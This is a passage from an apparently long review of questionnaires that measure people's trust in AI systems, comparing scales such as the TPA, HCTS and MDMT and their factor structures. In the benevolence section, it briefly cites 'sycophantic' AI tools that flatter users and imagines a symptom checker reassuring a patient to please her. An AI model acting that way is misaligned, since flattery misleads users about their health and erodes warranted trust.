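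### An experiment that could decide it

To separate the explanations, researchers would need favourable and unfavourable items for both attitudes. For the symptom checker they might look like this:

| | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | I have confidence in its advice. | I lack confidence in its advice. |
| Distrust | I have no suspicions about its advice. | I am suspicious of its advice. |

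Each of the four cells would need at least three or four items, some about how well the program works and some about what it is for. Each respondent would see the items in a different random order. If wording causes the two factors, items in the same column will load on the same factor, so "I lack confidence" will group with "I am suspicious". If distrust is a separate attitude, items in the same row will load on the same factor, so "I lack confidence" will group with "I have confidence" once it is reverse-scored. If there is one attitude and wording hardly matters, a single factor will account for the items in all four cells.

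The result could also reflect both an effect of wording and a real difference between the attitudes. Researchers could estimate the size of each with items in all four cells, but not with the TPA.

A second part of the experiment would test the claim about new users. One group of patients would learn only that the symptom checker exists, a second would watch it give good advice, and a third would watch it miss an obvious case of appendicitis. If there are two attitudes, the first and third groups should both have low trust, but only the third should have high distrust. If there is one, the first group should score between the other two on both trust and distrust items. Scharowski and colleagues compared good systems with bad ones but had no group that knew nothing about the system, so their data can't distinguish these two possibilities.

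Scharowski and colleagues also suggest testing whether distrust is a better predictor than low trust of how people use a system. If Luhmann was right, distrust should be especially good at predicting how often people take precautions, such as patients getting a second opinion.

Until someone runs such an experiment, researchers who use the TPA can report both averages, T and D, without asking any extra questions. Readers can then calculate the single score with the formula above, whereas they can't work out T and D from the single score alone.

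## Competence, benevolence, feeling and risk: what belongs in the score

Researchers building a trust scale have to decide which beliefs and feelings to ask about. The HCTS has items about competence, benevolence, risk and legal protection. Other scales have items about how well people understand a system, how fond of it they are or how human it seems. A correlation with trust isn't enough reason to include any of these. If people trusted expensive programs more than cheap ones, price would predict trust, but an item about price wouldn't measure it. A better test is to imagine a user who changes her mind about only one thing, such as how risky a program is, and ask whether her trust in it must change too.

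### Competence and its neighbours

Competence is the ability to do a task well, and nearly every trust scale covers it. It clearly belongs in the score, because a patient who comes to believe a symptom checker can't recognise appendicitis has less reason to expect help from it. Everett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust for all five types of AI system, though less strongly for chatbots and social robots than for automated vehicles and general algorithms.

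Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale from 2000, which is a different instrument from the HCTS, already covered much more than competence. According to Larasati and colleagues, Madsen and Gregor collected possible components of trust through structured group discussions and compared them with earlier research. The resulting scale has five components, with five statements for each.

| Component | Sample statement in short form | Alpha |
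|---|---|---|
| Reliability | I can rely on it to function properly. | 0.85 |
| Technical competence | It uses appropriate methods to reach decisions. | 0.74 |
| Understandability | It is easy to follow what it does. | 0.84 |
| Faith | I believe its advice even when I am not certain it is correct. | 0.88 |
| Personal attachment | I like using it for decision making. | 0.90 |

Reliability in this sense is close to predictability, the belief that a program will keep behaving as it has before. There is a good case for including it, because a patient who can't tell whether the next answer will be as good as the last has little to base her trust on. In *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024), people rated AI and human assistants on pairs of opposite adjectives, and "unpredictable–predictable" had almost the same loading (0.89) as "incompetent–competent"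 (0.90) on the same factor.

But predictability dropped out of the model in the Estonian voting study that preceded the HCTS, and a program can be predictably bad, like a symptom checker that tells everyone to rest and drink water. Language models add another difficulty because they can word their answers differently each time. Larasati and colleagues ask people whether they agree that the system responds the same way under the same conditions at different times. A patient whose chatbot gives equally sound advice in new words every day could reasonably agree or disagree. An item about whether the advice is consistently good would avoid this ambiguity.

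The case for including understandability in the score is weaker. Larasati and colleagues fitted a model with a single trust factor to their 16 items, and the two items about understanding had the lowest loadings (0.57 and 0.62, against 0.66 to 0.84 for the others). One reason may be that understanding can raise or lower trust. A patient who learns that a symptom checker matches her words against a short list may trust it less. Another reason may be that some of these items are about the user rather than the system. In *Trust in AI*, Üstün, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) drafted a scale for distance-learning students that included the item "I know how AI works". Only five of their thirteen expert reviewers considered that item essential. The reviewers rejected three of the four items on understanding, and the fourth failed in the factor analysis.

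The Trust of Automated Systems Test, a nine-item scale from 2020, combines a person's understanding of a system with their expectations of its performance. If researchers add the two, an engineer who understands a program well enough to be sure it performs badly will get a middling trust score. It makes more sense to measure understanding separately and find out whether it raises or lowers trust in a given system.

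### What "acts in my best interest" means

The HCTS includes a statement that the system will act in the respondent's best interest. A nine-item scale for generative AI, which Everett and colleagues list among current instruments, has nearly the same statement about programs "such as ChatGPT". A respondent could take it to be about the model, the company that makes it or the way the chatbot talks.

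Larasati and colleagues asked about helpfulness instead of benevolence, because benevolence can imply that the model itself wants to do the user good. *Mortal vs. Machine*, which proposes a scale for comparing trust in people and robots, also leaves benevolence out. One reason it gives is that current robots can't show genuine goodwill. Another is that many people drop out of surveys when they reach items about benevolence, which suggests that the problem is practical as well as philosophical.

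Everett and colleagues take the opposite view. They think moral trust depends on whether people treat an AI system as a moral agent, whether or not it is one. Their best argument is that people can think highly of a system's performance and still distrust it. Autonomous weapons might be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they consider the weapons less moral. In a preprint they cite on 20 AI systems, performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some systems, such as Google Maps, and morality was the stronger indicator for others, such as autonomous killer drones. A scale with only competence items would miss most of what matters to people about the drones.

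On the second reading, the statement is about the maker. The patient who suspects her insurer reads it this way, and her suspicion is about real intentions, whatever she thinks a program is. The simplest solution is to ask about the maker separately. Everett and colleagues list a 19-item trust in automation questionnaire that does this, with items such as "The developers are trustworthy". Few newer scales do the same. Üstün and colleagues drafted an item about the intentions and funding of AI providers, but their reviewers did not approve it.

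Other scales do not clearly separate the two. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, present eight items about the language model a person uses most. One is that the model will use the person's feedback to address errors and biases. They intend this item to measure whether developers take responsibility, but a user could easily think it is about whether the chatbot corrects itself when she points out a mistake.

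Some designers avoid the question by asking about purpose in a narrower sense. One 15-item system trustworthiness scale includes the statement that the system "is programmed specifically to complete this task". A program written to steal passwords would score well on this item because, as Everett and colleagues note, a system can have a specific purpose and unethical makers.

The third reading is about manner. A chatbot can write in a caring tone, so a user who agrees that it acts in her best interest may only mean that it is nice to her. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which people judged "sycophantic" AI tools, which flatter users or agree with them too readily, to be more intelligent and more moral. If the patient hopes that her pain is nothing serious and the symptom checker tells her so to please her, she might rate it as more benevolent even though it has acted against her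 interest.

Integrity, which means keeping to acceptable principles, has a similar problem. When a chatbot invents a reference, one user will call it dishonest and another inaccurate. In Shang and colleagues' data, "dishonest–honest" and "unfair–fair" grouped with reliability and competence, not with warmth. "Insincere–sincere" did not fit clearly in either group, so the researchers dropped it. This is some evidence that people judge a program's honesty largely by whether its statements are correct.

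Dropping benevolence altogether loses too much, because a patient who is suspicious of whoever controls the program has good reason not to trust its advice. *Mortal vs. Machine* offers a substitute, value congruence, which means that the robot or person weighs the considerations in a decision as the user would. An item for the symptom checker could be "It balances the danger of missing an illness against the nuisance of a wasted trip as I would." The patient can answer this without attributing wishes to software. Together with a separate item about the company, it would cover most of what researchers want to learn from a benevolence item.

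### Letting people answer "does not fit"

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman dealt with the problem differently, by including a "does not fit" option in their Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), a scale developed for robots on which people rate words and short phrases. HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists all 16 items of the 2021 version.

| Type of trust | Subscale | Items |
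|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent |
| Performance | Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous |
| Moral | Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity |

Malle and Ullman define trust as accepting vulnerability because one expects the other party's actions to show performance "and/or" morality. On this definition, a person can trust a calculator for its performance alone, without considering whether it is sincere.

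Letting people say that a question makes no sense makes a large difference to the scores. Suppose ten patients rate a symptom checker's sincerity from 1 to 7. Four give it a 6, and the other six think the word makes no sense for a program. If those six can say so, the average of the remaining ratings is 6. If they have to choose a number, they might all choose 1 because a program has no sincerity, which gives an average of 3, or 4 because it is in the middle, which gives 4.8. On an ordinary scale, researchers can't tell how many people were guessing at what they wanted.

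The option also has a drawback. The average of 6 comes from the four people willing to treat a program as something that can be sincere, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. If a friendlier version of the checker persuades more people to give a rating, the two versions' averages will describe different groups. Researchers should therefore report how many people chose "does not fit", which is itself a finding. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) describe a more general conflict. Researchers want a standard questionnaire that works for robots with very different capabilities, but they also want to explore social aspects of trust such as benevolence, which suit some robots much better than others.

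Malle and Ullman's definition lists benevolence as part of morality, but none of the MDMT's 16 items is about kindness or the user's interests, so a program could score well for being candid and principled while being indifferent to the patient. The database's reviewers nonetheless judged that the items capture the definition. They found that the scale met eight of their thirteen criteria, and that Malle and Ullman had not reported how they chose the number of factors or any test of validity. Everett and colleagues, however, count a sorting task and an experiment as evidence of validity. The database now recommends a second version, but according to its entry for that version (2024), the paper reports no test of reliability or validity and refers readers to Ullman's dissertation for much of the scale's development.

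### Feelings about a program and a program's warmth

Many researchers distinguish cognitive trust, which people base on evidence of what someone can do, from affective trust, which is emotional. The distinction comes from research on relationships between people. Shang and colleagues cite studies in which affective trust between people survived errors and short-term problems better than cognitive trust did. If this also holds for AI, two patients who consider the symptom checker equally competent may react very differently to its first mistake because their affective trust differs, and only a scale that covers feeling would detect that difference beforehand.

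The emotional components of Madsen and Gregor's scale, faith and personal attachment, were the strongest indicators of trust, according to Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short entry on the scale. Faith is easy to defend as part of the score because people need trust only when they can't be sure, and most definitions of trust come close to describing a patient who believes the checker's advice without being certain it is right. But the wording of a faith item can go too far. In Larasati and colleagues' version, respondents rate the statement that when they are unsure about the system's result, they believe the system rather than themselves. A sensible user of a medical program might disagree with that however good the program is, and anyone who agrees strongly may be trusting it too much.

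Attachment is harder to justify including in a trust score. A patient can enjoy using the symptom checker without believing what it says. Larasati and colleagues asked 53 people to rate the importance of 18 draft statements on a seven-point scale. Only the statement about feeling a sense of loss if the app were suddenly unavailable had a median below the midpoint. The researchers still kept the idea, in an item that also covers whether the system suits the user's preference. A patient who likes the app but could easily do without it has no clear way to answer that item.

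Shang and colleagues built a scale around the distinction between cognitive and affective trust. They collected 56 adjectives from earlier models of trust and turned them into 33 pairs of opposites. They then had 151 Americans each read two short scenarios about an assistant in healthcare, taxis, personal training or tutoring and rate the assistant on every pair. Factor analysis gave two factors. Eighteen pairs, such as "clueless–knowledgeable", made up the cognitive scale, and nine, such as "apathetic–empathetic" and "ignoring–caring", made up the affective one. Shang and colleagues dropped the other six because they did not belong clearly enough to either factor.

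The dropped pairs included "malicious–benevolent" and "harmful–well-intentioned". The remaining affective items are mostly about warmth, such as whether the assistant is sensitive, personal, cordial or patient. They describe the assistant, not the user's emotions. Shang and colleagues asked whether the system seemed caring, whereas Madsen and Gregor asked people whether they liked using a system. A patient who recognises a chatbot's empathetic tone but is irritated by it would score high on Shang and colleagues' affective trust scale and low on Madsen and Gregor's attachment scale, so "affective trust" may mean different things in different papers.

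The evidence for two factors is weaker than it looks, because Shang and colleagues probably tested the model on the same data that had suggested it, with the six dropped pairs still included. They report the confirmatory analysis as part of a second study, in which 44 people rated two chatbots and gave 88 sets of answers. But a two-factor model of the 27 remaining pairs has 323 degrees of freedom, and the paper reports 494, the number for all 33 original pairs. The reported chi-square (1,506) also gives the reported RMSEA (0.082) only if there were about 300 sets of answers, and the first study had 302.

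Their last study provides better support. A new group of 168 people read conversations that ChatGPT had written about a Wi-Fi problem and a personal conflict. They rated the assistant on the cognitive and affective items and on the moral items of the MDMT, and their answers formed three factors that largely matched the three sets of items. Affective trust helped predict people's overall trust, but the moral items did not. That is not strong evidence against moral trust, because the conversations varied the assistant's warmth and competence but were not meant to vary how ethical it was.

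Even if warmth and competence are separate factors, people's judgements of one affect their judgements of the other. The two factors correlated at 0.78 in the first study. In the second, ChatGPT wrote a warm and a cold version of an assistant's replies to someone who felt lonely. The warm version scored 0.95 points higher on the seven-point affective scale and 0.80 points higher on the cognitive scale. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), an experiment with an attentive robotic dog, cites earlier research finding that a robot's attentiveness, like its competence, could shape cognitive trust.

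In the last study, warmth made little difference to overall trust when the assistant seemed competent, but a large difference when it did not. If this holds outside the laboratory, a friendly tone raises trust most in the programs that deserve it least. Warmth is therefore worth measuring, but it should be kept out of the trust score, where a high rating for warmth would offset a low one for the quality of advice.

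Four of the 21 items in Üstün and colleagues' final scale are about anthropomorphism, the impression that a program is like a person, including one about whether AI uses human-like humour. They included the dimension because studies suggest that human-like qualities affect trust, but something can affect trust without being part of it. If a student notices that a chatbot has started making jokes, her trust score will go up even if she finds its answers no more believable.

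### Why some scales have one factor and others five

New scales for language models and AI systems disagree about how many dimensions there are.

| Scale | Respondents | Items | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | 151 Americans who read scenarios | 27 | Two |
| Larasati and colleagues | 300 crowd workers who watched a video | 16 | Eight, specified in advance |
| Yankouskaya and colleagues | 752 regular users of language models in Britain | 8 | One |
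| Üstün and colleagues | 837 distance-learning students in Turkey | 21 | Five |

The scale with one factor is the PT-LLM-8, for which Yankouskaya and colleagues collected data in 2025. They started from a technical framework for testing language models and wrote one item for each of eight qualities: truthfulness, privacy, fairness, safety, robustness, transparency, accountability and compliance with the law. Compliance with the law replaced the framework's machine ethics, because they thought users couldn't give reliable answers about machine ethics. Respondents rate each item from 0 to 10.

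With only one item per quality, the analysis could hardly have found eight factors. If people had eight separate opinions that correlated at 0.7, and every item loaded 0.8 on its own opinion, two items about different qualities would correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.448. With one item per quality, every pair of items would have this correlation, and a one-factor model would fit perfectly. With two items per quality, items about the same quality would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, while items about different qualities would still correlate at 0.448, and a single factor couldn't account for the difference. Larasati and colleagues had two items for each of their eight factors, and a one-factor model fitted their data badly. The two results are compatible, and users of language models may well distinguish several of the qualities in the PT-LLM-8.

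There are signs of this in the data. Yankouskaya and colleagues explored the answers of half their sample and tested the one-factor model on the other half. The model reached a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.09, but only after they allowed some items to be related in ways the single factor does not explain. They argued that an RMSEA of 0.09 could easily arise by chance in such a small model. But in their own simulations of a correct model, 95% of RMSEA values fell between about 0.05 and 0.08, so some of the misfit is probably real.

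The number of factors also depends on which items the designers include, since a scale with no items on humour or empathy can't produce a factor for them. Üstün and colleagues wrote items about eight dimensions and found five factors: justice, usefulness, trust, ethics and privacy, and anthropomorphism. Trust is one of the five, with items such as "I trust the responses generated by AI", so the total score combines trust with four other factors that may explain it.

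Familiarity may also matter. Yankouskaya and colleagues accepted only people who used a language model almost daily or relied on it heavily. These people have already decided that the model is good enough, and their general opinion of it may influence all their answers. Each item also begins with "I trust my primary LLM will", although the scale is supposed to measure perceived trustworthiness, not trust. The repeated phrase probably makes the answers more alike.

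Even scales with several factors seem to capture a general opinion of the system. In the exploratory analysis by Üstün and colleagues, the first factor accounted for 42% of the variance and the second for only 6%. Everett and colleagues mention a study in which people's ratings of a chatbot's ability, benevolence and integrity formed a single factor of trustworthiness, which influenced trust. People who think well of an AI system tend to think well of it in most respects, and a scale with enough items will also pick up the exceptions. The disagreement about what belongs in the score is therefore partly about how much detail to measure.

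People can rate qualities differently even when a scale has only one factor. Respondents to the PT-LLM-8 gave their language model an average of 7.9 out of 10 for performing well across topics but only 5.9 for handling personal data securely. Factor analysis does not detect such gaps because it depends only on whether people who rate one item above its average also tend to rate the other items above theirs. Yankouskaya and colleagues sensibly suggest looking at the separate items as well as the total.

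### A surgeon who knows the risk

Nearly everyone links risk to trust, but they disagree about how the two are related. For Mayer and colleagues, risk is a condition for trust, since people need to trust only where something could go wrong. *Trust in Online Technology* likewise uses risk to distinguish trust from confidence. A confident person has such strong evidence for a good outcome that they hardly consider bad ones, whereas someone who trusts recognises the risk and accepts it. In the HCTS, by contrast, perceiving more risk lowers a person's trust score.

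Suppose a surgeon fills in the HCTS for two AI programs she uses. One marks the edge of a tumour on a screen while she operates. She thinks it is excellent, but knows that an error could leave part of the tumour behind or lead her to cut a nerve. The other program schedules the operating theatre. It is fairly good, and its mistakes are only a nuisance.

| | Tumour program | Scheduling program |
|---|---|---|
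| Competence | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Perceived risk, as answered | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Benevolence | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Structural assurance | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| HCTS score | 3.56 | 4.22 |
| Average without the risk items | 4.29 | 4.00 |

The surgeon's HCTS score is higher for the scheduling program than for the tumour program, yet she lets the tumour program guide her scalpel because she thinks it is better at its job. Without the risk items, the tumour program scores higher. Her awareness of the danger is accurate, but a surgeon who wrongly saw no risk in the tumour program would get a higher trust score.

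The HCTS's reversed scoring of risk is partly justified, because "risky" can mean either that an error would do great harm or that an error is likely. If the surgeon calls the program risky because it often marks the wrong tissue, she has less reason to trust it, and the reversed score is right. The HCTS items don't separate the two meanings. Researchers could ask separately how serious an error would be and how likely one is. Only the second answer would belong in a trust score, and it would overlap a good deal with competence.

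Mayer and colleagues' definition handles the surgeon's case better but leaves a problem. Researchers using it would ask whether she is willing to let the program guide her when she can't check it. She might say yes and score high despite the danger, while a more cautious colleague with the same opinion of the program might say no. Willingness depends partly on how much risk a person is prepared to take, so risk still affects the answers even when the scale leaves out the risk items.

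Contact-tracing users who saw more risk in the Estonian app trusted it less. That result is as compatible with risk being a cause of trust or distrust as with risk being part of trust, as the HCTS treats it. Üstün and colleagues' experience suggests that risk does not combine well with the other items in a trust score. They wrote four items about risk, including the HCTS statement that interacting with the system is risky, and dropped all four before the final version. Twelve of the thirteen reviewers considered one of them, about being cautious of AI's potential risks, essential, but it failed in the factor analysis. The negative wording may have contributed, as it may have with the TPA's distrust items.

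Risk is probably most useful in the question. Researchers can tell respondents what is at stake, or ask them, and then compare trust scores only between systems with similar stakes. For example, they would compare the surgeon's scores for the tumour program with her scores for another program she uses during operations.

### Does the law make a program more trusted?

Structural assurance raises the same issue. Suppose another surgeon uses the tumour program in a country with no law on surgical AI, and answers 1 to both items. If a new law guaranteed compensation for patients harmed by such programs, she might change both answers to 5. Her HCTS score would rise by 8/9, or 0.89 points, although the program would be no better at finding tumours and her opinion of it might not have changed.

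McKnight, whose work on online shopping gave the HCTS this construct, treats trust in institutions as separate from trust in a specific technology. Larasati and colleagues therefore left institutional trust out of their scale at first, but added it as "institutional credibility" after people in their focus group kept mentioning certification. In the one-factor model of the final scale, its two items had loadings of 0.81 and 0.84, among the highest of the 16 items. This suggests that institutional credibility is relevant to what ordinary people mean when they say they trust a medical program.

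The explanation may be that laws and institutions serve two purposes. A regulator that tests the tumour program before approving it gives the surgeon evidence that the program works, which is a reason to trust it. Compensation gives her no such evidence, but it reduces her loss if the program fails, so she could use the program even if she trusted it less. Larasati and colleagues' items are mostly about the first purpose, since they mention a reputable institution and a credible regulation process, though one also mentions consumer protections. The HCTS items are mostly about the second, since they cover whether legal and technological structures protect the user.

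The PT-LLM-8 also has an item about the law, but it is about whether the model's responses comply with laws and regulations. A user could think that her chatbot never breaks the law and also that the law would not help her if the chatbot's advice made her ill. Researchers who want to include legal protection should report it next to the trust score and say whether they asked about the model's compliance or the user's protection. One member of the focus group suggested that a medical AI should go through a residency with real physicians. Passing it would give patients a reason to trust the program, even in a country where they had no right to compensation.

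## What happens when instruments are compared

Scales with different items can give similar results. Larasati and colleagues wrote separate items for reliability and helpfulness, and people answered both in nearly the same way. Researchers have to compare scales directly to find out how much the choice of scale matters.

Two trust questionnaires can differ in content, scores or conclusions. Suppose a hospital tests an old and a new version of a symptom checker, and its patients fill in both questionnaires. The questionnaires differ in content if only one has items about the makers' intentions. They differ in scores if the patients who score highest on one don't score highest on the other, and in conclusions if the new version seems to raise trust on only one.

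Differences in content are well documented because anyone can read the items. Scores have been compared directly in only a few studies, since researchers rarely give two trust questionnaires to the same people. The hospital would care most about conclusions, but the direct evidence there is weakest. It comes from a few experiments, most of them small, and people infer the rest from differences in content and scores.

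### What the items cover

Bach, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems*, searched two databases for research published between 2011 and May 2021 and kept 23 studies. Only seven defined trust. Four of these used Mayer and colleagues' definition, two used Lee and See's, and one used its own. Surveys were the most common method, used in 16 studies. In 12 of the 16, the researchers used only a questionnaire they had written themselves. One of these 12 questionnaires recorded participants' backgrounds and another their preferred designs, so those two were not trust scales. Only two studies relied entirely on existing questionnaires.

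The review covers few studies, most of which predate chatbots based on large language models. *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction* (Akyurt, 2026), a thesis at the University of Padua, covers more recent work. Akyurt screened 840 studies of how people interact with AI and robots, kept 63 published between 2023 and 2026, and coded 263 questionnaire items as being about performance, benevolence, integrity or overall trust. She also recorded whether researchers had used each scale in full and whether they had altered any items. Her four codes do not separately cover risk, legal protection or whether people understand the system, so the coding scheme itself depends on a view of what trust includes.

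The problem extends beyond questionnaires. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) reviewed questionnaires together with records of behaviour and bodily signals, and listed whether each method measures judgements of trustworthiness, trust as an attitude, or trusting behaviour.

Alsaid, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring trust*, compared the wording of 46 questionnaires with 626 items, from research on automation, relationships between people and online shopping. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so researchers can calculate how close two questionnaires are in meaning without anyone filling them in.

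Software that compares the wording of questionnaires can cover far more of them than any group of respondents would tolerate. But similar wording doesn't guarantee similar answers. Words with opposite meanings often occur in the same contexts, so the software may rate "I trust it" and "I distrust it" as similar, even though someone who agrees with one will usually disagree with the other.

Most trust scales developed after the TPA build on it and overlap heavily with it, according to *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022). One of them is an eight-item scale by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, which some papers call the TAI and others the TXAI. It is meant for explainable AI, or systems that give users some account of how they reach their output. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) reviews earlier scales and finds some too closely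 tied to one application or experiment to be useful for such systems. Another scale had only two questions, one about whether people trust a machine and one about whether they are prepared to rely on it.

Hoffman's items cover confidence in the tool, its predictability, reliability and speed, feeling safe when relying on it, being wary of it, whether it does better than a novice, and liking to use it. The table gives a rough count of items by topic for four scales.

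| Scale | How well the system works | Its intentions or character | Risk and legal protection | The person's own attitude or feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPA (12 items) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| HCTS (9 items) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| MDMT (16 items) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hoffman's scale (8 items) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Another reader might classify an item or two differently, such as the TPA's "It provides security", but the overall pattern would stay the same. Nearly half of the HCTS is about risk and the law, which two of the other scales leave out. Hoffman's scale has no item about intentions, so a patient who suspects her insurer could express this only indirectly, for example by saying she is wary of the checker.

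### The same people, two questionnaires

Perrig, Scharowski and Brühlmann tested the TPA and Hoffman's scale together in 2023, using an AI system that estimates the value of real estate. Hoffman's scale fitted a one-factor model well and the TPA fitted a two-factor model acceptably, but only after the researchers had removed some items. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues call this work preliminary because little was at stake and the system never failed.

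They therefore included both the TPA and Hoffman's scale in their experiment with videos of chatbots and automated cars. The shorter, final paper focuses on the TPA and covers Hoffman's scale in the supplementary material. Across all the ratings, scores on Hoffman's scale correlated at 0.93 with the TPA's trust score and at −0.70 with its distrust score.

The large differences between the videos inflate these correlations, just as they inflated the correlation between the TPA's own two scores. The table includes correlations with this effect removed in the same way, using the published means and standard deviations. It also gives the share of pairs of people that two scores would rank in opposite order if the answers were normally distributed.

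| Hoffman's scale compared with | Correlation, all ratings | Correlation, people who watched the same video | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPA trust score | 0.93 | 0.87 | About 16% |
| TPA distrust score (reversed) | 0.70 | 0.45 | About 35% |

A correlation of 0.87 is high, because random error alone would keep two questionnaires from correlating perfectly even if they measured the same attitude. If one team used Hoffman's scale and another used the TPA's trust items, they would mostly identify the same people as trusting. If the second team used the TPA's distrust items instead, the teams would disagree about which person was more trusting in more than a third of all pairs of people. These results suggest that people's ranking depends more on the choice between trust and distrust items than on the choice between these two questionnaires.

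The agreement is less impressive because the two questionnaires are not independent. Hoffman and colleagues took some of their items from earlier scales, including the TPA. People also filled in both questionnaires in the same sitting, which tends to make answers more alike.

A comparison of less closely related scales gave a very different result. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared the TPA with a scale that Eric Chancey and colleagues adapted in 2017 from Madsen and Gregor's. Chancey's scale has three parts, named after Lee and See's three grounds for trust: performance, process and purpose. The data came from four experiments in which 129 students did several tasks at once in a simple flight simulator while an imperfect alarm system helped them watch the gauges.

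The TPA and Chancey's scale were only weakly related, mostly because of the TPA's distrust items. These did not predict any of the three parts of Chancey's scale, while the trust items predicted all three with small to medium effects. Yamani and colleagues conclude that researchers who start from Lee and See's theory should not measure trust with the TPA, because its distrust items may not measure what Lee and See meant by trust.

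The evidence that the scales differ is good, but it doesn't show that Chancey's scale is closer to the theory. Its "purpose" items are Madsen and Gregor's items on faith, whereas Lee and See used "purpose" to mean designers' reasons for building a system. A student could have a lot of faith in an alarm without knowing why someone built it. The TPA's items about deception and intent are arguably closer to what Lee and See meant.

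The students' two questionnaires may have agreed less closely than the other pair partly because all the students worked with the same kind of alarm, so their ratings could not differ as much as those of a working and a failing chatbot. That can explain only part of the gap, because Hoffman's scale and the TPA's trust items agreed closely even among people who had watched the same video. Shared items probably explain more of it. Yamani and colleagues also included distrust in the TPA's overall factor, whereas the 0.93 is for the trust items alone. No one has yet given the HCTS, the TPA, Hoffman's scale and the MDMT to the same large group of people, which would show how far the results depend on which two scales are compared.

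### Agreeing about people but not about designs

Two scales can correlate highly and still produce different average scores, and designers rely on average scores when they compare two versions of a product.

Suppose the hospital makes its symptom checker much faster but changes nothing else. Patients fill in Hoffman's scale and the TPA's trust items, which correlate at 0.93 among patients using the same version. Hoffman's scale has eight items, including one about speed. Every patient with the new version scores that item two points higher than they would have with the old one, and gives the same answers to everything else. Their average on Hoffman's scale rises by 2 / 8, or 0.25 points. The TPA has no item about speed, so their score on it stays the same.

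With 200 patients per version and a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.8 × √(2 / 200), or 0.08. The rise on Hoffman's scale is about three times that, so it is clearly significant. The researchers would conclude that the new version increased trust if they used Hoffman's scale, but would find no change if they used the other. Yet if they pooled the patients from both versions, the correlation between the two scales would fall only from 0.93 to 0.92.

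The ratings of chatbots and cars show a milder case of the same thing. The averages below are from the preprint by Scharowski and colleagues. They differ slightly from those in the final paper because they exclude the TPA items about wariness and familiarity.

| | TPA trust (1 to 7) | TPA distrust (1 to 7) | Hoffman's scale (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working chatbot | 4.53 | 2.13 | 3.55 |
| Working car | 4.13 | 2.63 | 3.14 |
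| Failing chatbot | 1.78 | 4.60 | 1.73 |
| Failing car | 1.86 | 4.69 | 1.65 |

All three scores separate the working systems from the failing ones by a wide margin. The results differ more on whether people trust chatbots more than cars. In rank-based tests, the chatbots and cars differed significantly on Hoffman's scale and on the TPA's distrust score, but not on the TPA's trust score. For the two working systems, the gap was about 0.5 standard deviations on Hoffman's scale and 0.3 on the TPA's trust score. The speed item may have contributed, since a chatbot that answers at once seems quicker than a car in city traffic.

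For the failing systems, the order reverses between the scales, with the car scoring slightly higher than the chatbot on the TPA's trust items and slightly lower on Hoffman's scale. These gaps of 0.08 points could be chance, and a second set of tests found that the type of system had a significant but tiny effect on all three scores. So this is only weak evidence that the scales lead to different conclusions. Almost any scale will detect a large difference in quality, but the choice of scale can decide the result when the systems are similar.

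The four flight-simulator experiments provide more direct evidence, because the researchers used both scales to study the same changes.

| What the researchers varied | Result on the TPA | Result on Chancey's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of a tracking task | Trust fell when the task was harder | Trust fell when the task was harder |
| Priority of the tracking task | Priority made no such difference | Giving it priority removed the effect of task load on performance-based trust |
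| Two tasks or three | Trust was higher with three | No difference |
| Number of interruptions, and task load | No effect of either | Task load had an effect, interruptions did not |

In three of the four comparisons, a researcher would have reported a different result with the other scale. Subscales within a single scale can also disagree. In the first experiment, the harder task lowered the performance and process scores on Chancey's scale, but not the purpose score.

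Comparing scales by whether each shows a significant effect may exaggerate the conflict, because an effect that is significant on one scale and not on another can be nearly the same size on both. The experiments averaged about 32 students each. Suppose a change lowers trust by 0.40 standard deviations on one scale and 0.30 on the other, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.18. The first effect is 2.2 standard errors from zero and counts as significant. The second is 1.7 standard errors from zero and doesn't, even though the two estimates are similar. To show that two scales really disagree, researchers have to put both scores in the same units and test whether the change affected one more than the other.

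It is also unclear which scale measured trust better, since a scale that reacts to more changes isn't necessarily more accurate. Giving students more to do did not make the alarm any worse. A fall in the score could mean that busy students had less chance to notice when the alarm was correct, or that they were tired and annoyed.

Even items from the same questionnaire can lead to different conclusions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) compares three kinds of support from AI models that identify features a person can recognise, then predict from them. When the analysis included all participants, neither the average of eight trust items (p = 0.19) nor any single item differed significantly between the three. After the researchers excluded participants who had not interacted with the system, the average still did not differ significantly (p = 0.13),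 but item 7 did (p = 0.044, corrected for testing eight items). Researchers who made the same exclusion but measured trust with item 7 alone would have reported an effect.

The effect on item 7 is fragile because it only just passed the 0.05 threshold and depended on excluding people for what they did during the experiment, which can leave groups that differ in other ways. The example is still useful because many researchers write their own short questionnaires. If the effect is real, whether a team with a three-item questionnaire found a difference between the designs would depend on whether its items happened to resemble item 7 or the others.

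### Two symptom checkers

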